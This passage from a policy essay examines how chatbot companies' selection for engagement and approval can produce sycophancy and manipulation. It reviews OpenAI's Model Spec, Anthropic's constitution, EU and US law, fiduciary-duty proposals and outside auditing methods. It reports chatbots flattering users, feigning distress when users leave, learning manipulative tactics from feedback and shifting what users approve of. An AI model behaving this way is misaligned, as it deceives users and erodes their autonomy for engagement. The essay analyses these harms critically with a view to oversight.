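A company can also change the reward signal by having people rate an answer after they find out where it led. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested a version of this by showing evaluators a simulation of what would follow from a chatbot's advice before asking for a rating. For shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses, training on these later ratings served users better than training on immediate ones. People can judge the outcomes of these choices fairly soon, but a simulation of how someone's life would go after leaving a partner would be little more than the model's guess. Later approval is also no use if the chatbot has changed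 what the person approves of, as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob.

Limits on engagement metrics work differently, because they restrict what the company may select for. A company can still track how many people return, since a sudden fall may mean that something is broken. It could reject any new version that lowers the return rate too much, then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as whether people finished what they came to do. That would remove most of the pressure to increase engagement that builds up over twenty rounds of selection. However, selecting for thumbs-up ratings can create the same pressure.

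Letting users set the chatbot's personality is more useful if flattery can't return. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes between defaults that the model may adjust from context, such as tone, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, such as truthfulness and objectivity. If that works, the chatbot won't agree with users just because they sound as if they want it to.

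### What the companies' published rules promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has strong rules on manipulation. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) included a "red line" against letting anyone use its models to manipulate people at scale or undermine human autonomy, and added a section telling the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old text with the version of 29 October 2026 and found the red lines unchanged.

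In a passage of the 2026 version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how a user might respond after more thought or more information, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision, because that would be paternalistic.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance and has the model adapt its style to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. It is doubtful that style and substance can be separated this way, since warmth and praise are partly style. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers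 and so give little guidance on hard cases.

The rules on engagement are looser. OpenAI's October 2025 list of goals that a model must not adopt included revenue and upselling but not time spent. In March 2026 OpenAI described the section containing that list as committing it to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording leaves the company to decide what time on the site is beneficial.

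Instructing a chatbot not to keep people talking also doesn't control which version the company releases. Several versions could follow the Spec in every conversation, and the company could still choose the one that brought the most people back. OpenAI's commitment does extend to how it trains its models, but OpenAI classes this as a promise that goes "beyond directly measurable model behavior", so nobody can check it by talking to ChatGPT.

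Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more explicit about engagement. It says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, and that people should return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the document is used directly in training and that Claude may not always live up to it. Like OpenAI's Spec, the constitution describes how the model should behave but not the tests the company uses to choose between models.

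Outsiders can check part of this by running the scenarios OpenAI has released, which it uses to measure whether its models follow the Spec. But the scenarios include only a few examples for each rule, and the Spec describes the model, not the whole product with its memory and custom instructions. Klem and Peters found ChatGPT's consumer app much more sycophantic than its API, so a model could pass tests run through the API and still flatter people in the app.

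A failed test would also prove little, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do and acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) concludes that people can find out how well the models follow the Spec only by using them. There is also no common standard for what a company should disclose. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing such documents and set out to supply some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. A useful addition would be a list of the metrics a company uses to choose between model versions.

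### Lange's design principles

Lange proposes three principles for companies whose products invite people into a relationship. A company should not design a companion to make commitments the company won't honour, such as "I'll always be here for you". It should separate its commercial interests from its power to rewrite the companion, through independent review of updates that affect existing relationships, compulsory notice, and restrictions on making money from what users confide. It should also provide continuity, or at least soften the loss, by letting people take their history elsewhere, helping them when a service closes, and letting them decline, for a period, updates that change the companion's personality.

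Independent review is the most valuable of these, because it is the only one that limits the company's power to optimise. Portability matters more than it seems to, because it can reduce how much the company can charge attached users. In the earlier example, attachment let the company charge a user up to $15 a month more. If being able to take the history along made leaving feel only a third as bad, the most it could add would fall to $5. European law gives people a right to move data they have provided, but that right probably doesn't cover what the company has inferred about them.

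The right to decline an update is harder to defend. If OpenAI had offered that right in August 2025, many of the people most attached to GPT-4o would have kept a model that handled delusions badly. A company could exempt safety fixes, but it would then be tempted to call every change a safety fix, so the independent reviewer would have to decide which changes qualify. Lange accepts that the principles reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the company still controls the companion from outside the relationship.

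### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
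- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The test can cover accidental manipulation despite the word "purposefully", because it includes effects as well as aims. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because those techniques earn good feedback in training, which is very close to what Williams and colleagues produced in their experiment. The guidelines are more lenient when the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

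Significant harm is the harder requirement. A regulator might be able to show it for one person whom a chatbot encouraged to stop taking medication. But if an update shifts a billion people by 0.05 standard deviations, a regulator could identify hardly anyone it significantly harmed, even if it added hundreds of thousands of severe cases. The Act recognises harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator with good statistics could try to prove significant harm that way, but the company holds those statistics.

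The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, addresses the problem earlier. It lists "harmful manipulation" of large populations as one of four risks that companies making the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties. The companies report to the Commission's AI Office, so the code narrows the knowledge gap for the regulator but not for users.

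Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate people, but it does not cover private chats. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores what its users provide and disseminates it to the public. A site where users publish characters for others to talk to might qualify, at least in part.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It could apply to ChatGPT through its search feature, for which OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users in the six months to September 2025. A service designated as a very large search engine must assess risks, including risks to mental well-being, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Article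 25, which bans manipulative interface design, would not cover it because that article applies only to platforms. It is also unsettled how far the search engine duties extend to ordinary conversation.

If they do reach that far, Article 40 could do more to narrow the gap in knowledge than anything else in force. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, include the results of A/B tests on new features among their examples of data that researchers can request.

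European consumer law also prohibits unfair commercial practices that distort people's decisions, whether or not the product is a platform. The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act would build on that law with rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text. A rule against addictive design would suit this problem better than Article 5 if it applied to how a company selects a chatbot's manner, as well as to visible features such as endless scrolling.

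### What American law covers

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It defines them as chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may cover general-purpose chatbots too. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

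These duties do little to reduce the asymmetry. By OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2% of teenagers chat long enough at a stretch to see the reminder. Legislators removed the part of the bill aimed at optimisation, which in an early draft would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or rewarding people at unpredictable intervals. New York's law, in force since November 2025, is similar but extends the reminders to adults.

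Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, comes closer. For minors, it targets "manipulative engagement techniques", including excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use, and feigned distress when a user tries to leave. This description fits both the flattery of April 2025 and the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. But a company could often truthfully say that nobody designed the praise to prolong use, because the praise resulted from selection during training.

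The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers. It can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, which fits an A/B-tested product well. But the same policy normally excludes emotional harm, which many of the users in this case suffered.

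The FTC can also demand documents that no user or researcher could get. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If the FTC investigates a particular company, it can compel testimony and could ask how the company selects its models.

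Deception law makes the companies' promises partly enforceable. If OpenAI tells the public that it doesn't optimise for time spent and then knowingly optimises for it, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Published rules are therefore more valuable than they look, but the legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to add that their models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

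### Whether the law would have caught the April 2025 update

None of these laws would probably have stopped OpenAI from releasing HH. Some might have helped afterwards.

| Law | In force in April 2025? | Would it cover an update like HH today? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, but without fines until August | Only with proof of distorted decisions and significant harm |
| AI Act, code of practice | No | The company should have assessed the risk beforehand |
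| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Yes | Probably not, because a private chat isn't a platform |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Detailed rules came in October | Researchers might get the test results afterwards |
| California's SB 243 | No | Flattery, no; failures with suicidal users, perhaps |
| Washington's HB 2225 | No | From 2027, for minors, if the praise was meant to prolong use |
| FTC powers | Yes | Possibly, after an investigation |

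A milder version of HH that nobody complained about might have stayed in use for a year. Regulators would have had no reason to investigate it, even though they had time to act. A law that depends on complaints will therefore work worst in the cases where users most need it.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the companies to let independent auditors test for "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and to notify users who had received harmful ones. OpenAI had not announced any such notices after HH. The letter has no legal force, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue.

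### A duty of loyalty

Legislators could require companies to act in their users' interests, rather than prohibit particular techniques. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, set out the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Doctors and lawyers know far more than their clients, who can't easily check their work and have to reveal sensitive things to get help. The law therefore makes these professionals fiduciaries, who owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that online companies that invite people's trust and collect their data are in a similar position. Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's, but they could not win someone's trust and then use what they had learned against that person.

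The comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits the social networks Balkin had in mind, because people ask ChatGPT questions they don't ask Facebook, such as whether to sue their landlord.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by holding people's attention and selling it, serving users faithfully would mean giving up much of its income, so the directors can't be loyal to both. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but they don't build their whole business on them. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract legislators from breaking them up or banning harmful business models.

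Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders have never allowed them to break the law. A factory can't dump poison in a river just because doing so would raise its profits, and if the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within that limit too. A duty of loyalty also doesn't rule out competition law.

Balkin's answer seems legally right, but the objection still holds in practice, because a company under pressure will read a vague duty as narrowly as it can, and courts may allow it. How serious this is depends on the business model. A company that depends on subscriptions gives up less by being loyal than one that depends on ads or attachment, so the companies whose users need the duty least would find it easiest to keep.

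OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects. This weakens the argument that shareholders must come first. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so users can't.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog made the duty more concrete in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their proposal, a company could not design its tools or use people's data in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust it. Applied to a chatbot, this would prohibit a company from keeping a version because it brought more users back, if the company knew that version was worse for them.

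A company could avoid a rule based on what it knows by never measuring its users' welfare. Facebook's critics taught other companies not to publish their findings, and a badly drafted duty could discourage them from doing the research at all. The duty would have to come with a duty to test. The April 2025 case also suggests this, because the conduct of OpenAI's managers was closer to carelessness than to disloyalty.

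### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Researchers without the company's data can't measure small effects on people, because they would need tens of thousands of participants. Measuring the chatbot is much cheaper. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies to a fixed set of personal dilemmas are sycophantic, and an update raises this to 60%. The rule of thumb for A/B tests gives a sample size of 16 × 0.25 / 0.1², so 400 replies before the update and 400 after it are enough to detect the change. Detecting a two-point rise would take 10,000 replies each time, which a university could still manage. An outside group that ran such a test every day would probably have noticed HH within a day of its release.

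OpenAI's terms prohibit automated extraction of answers, which is an obstacle for outside researchers. They can automate tests through the API, but it is a different product from ChatGPT. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. This would place little burden on companies, and regulators could make it compulsory.

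Researchers can't use fixed prompts to study what differs between users, such as memory, ads or experiments. For that, they need to see many people's accounts. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, describe a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. A single user couldn't find this out, since each sees only their own ads. Researchers can use this kind of audit to check which groups an advertising system reaches, but not whether the company has trained its model to bring up shopping more often.

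Data donation, which Dash and colleagues used to study ChatGPT's memory, works in a similar way. If a standing panel of 10,000 people donated their chats continuously and a company gave a new version to 1% of its users, about 100 panel members would get it. With 20 relevant replies from each, researchers could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in how often the chatbot flattered people. In practice the panel would need to be larger, because replies to the same person resemble one another. Researchers would also have to know which members had the new version, and OpenAI makes that harder by scrambling the names of its switches.

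Complaints are another source of evidence. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. They sorted these into 12 categories and tracked each over time. Some complaints rose suddenly after particular events on a platform, while others, such as grief over discontinued companions, grew steadily.

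The method is quick and needs nothing from the companies. But in a check of 50 posts that the filter had accepted, only 70% concerned harm from AI. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than average, and the method misses users whom flattery has convinced, because they don't complain. Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes one of the chatbots, though they have released summaries of the posts for others to examine.

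Outsiders still can't see which experiments a company runs or what it learns from them. Regulators could require a public register, as they do for drug trials. Before any large test of a chatbot's manner, the company would file what it was changing, how many people were in the test, and the metric that would decide the winner. Afterwards it would file the results, including any measure of users' welfare. Users wouldn't have to consent to each test, but anyone could see what the company selects for. The register would also remove the advantage of staying quiet, because a company's rivals would have to publish their results too.

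Audits can cover what a company won't publish. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for regular independent audits of advertising in chatbots, strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, and a ban on paid influence over answers. Lange wants a similar separation for AI companions.

Audits have failed before, however. Under an earlier settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to pay an outside firm to assess its privacy practices. In 2017 that firm, PwC, judged Facebook's controls effective, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. Auditors need to know what to look for, and they do better work when the company they are checking doesn't choose them.

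### What the remedies cost

Privacy is the most obvious problem. Researchers can't study conversations about illness or marriage without reading them or running a model over them, and donated chats often contain secrets about people who never agreed to share them. A register of experiments avoids most of this, since A/B test results are a few averages. Results for small groups, such as users in distress, need more care, and approved researchers could examine them on the company's own computers.

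Requiring advance notice would also delay improvements. Meta released eight models in about nine months, or one every 34 days, so 30 days' notice of each would have delayed every improvement by about the usual gap between releases. Delaying safety updates, such as the one that improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress in October 2025, could do serious harm. Any sensible rule would let a company release urgent fixes, or withdraw a version like HH, immediately and explain afterwards.

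Registers and audits would burden small companies more than OpenAI, which could leave users with fewer alternatives. Legislators can reduce this risk by applying the duties only to companies above a certain number of users, as the Digital Services Act does. But that would exempt some of the companion apps with the most pressing conflicts of interest, because they are small.

The hardest drawback to limit is paternalism. Some users know that ChatGPT flatters them and want it to continue. If a company or a regulator overrides what users ask for because it knows better, it relies on the same superior knowledge that caused the worry. Telling people what the company has optimised for, and letting them choose in a calm moment, respects them more than deciding for them. But it leaves some people with a chatbot that harms them. Most people would accept a rule that protects children, or someone in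 a psychotic episode, without their agreement.
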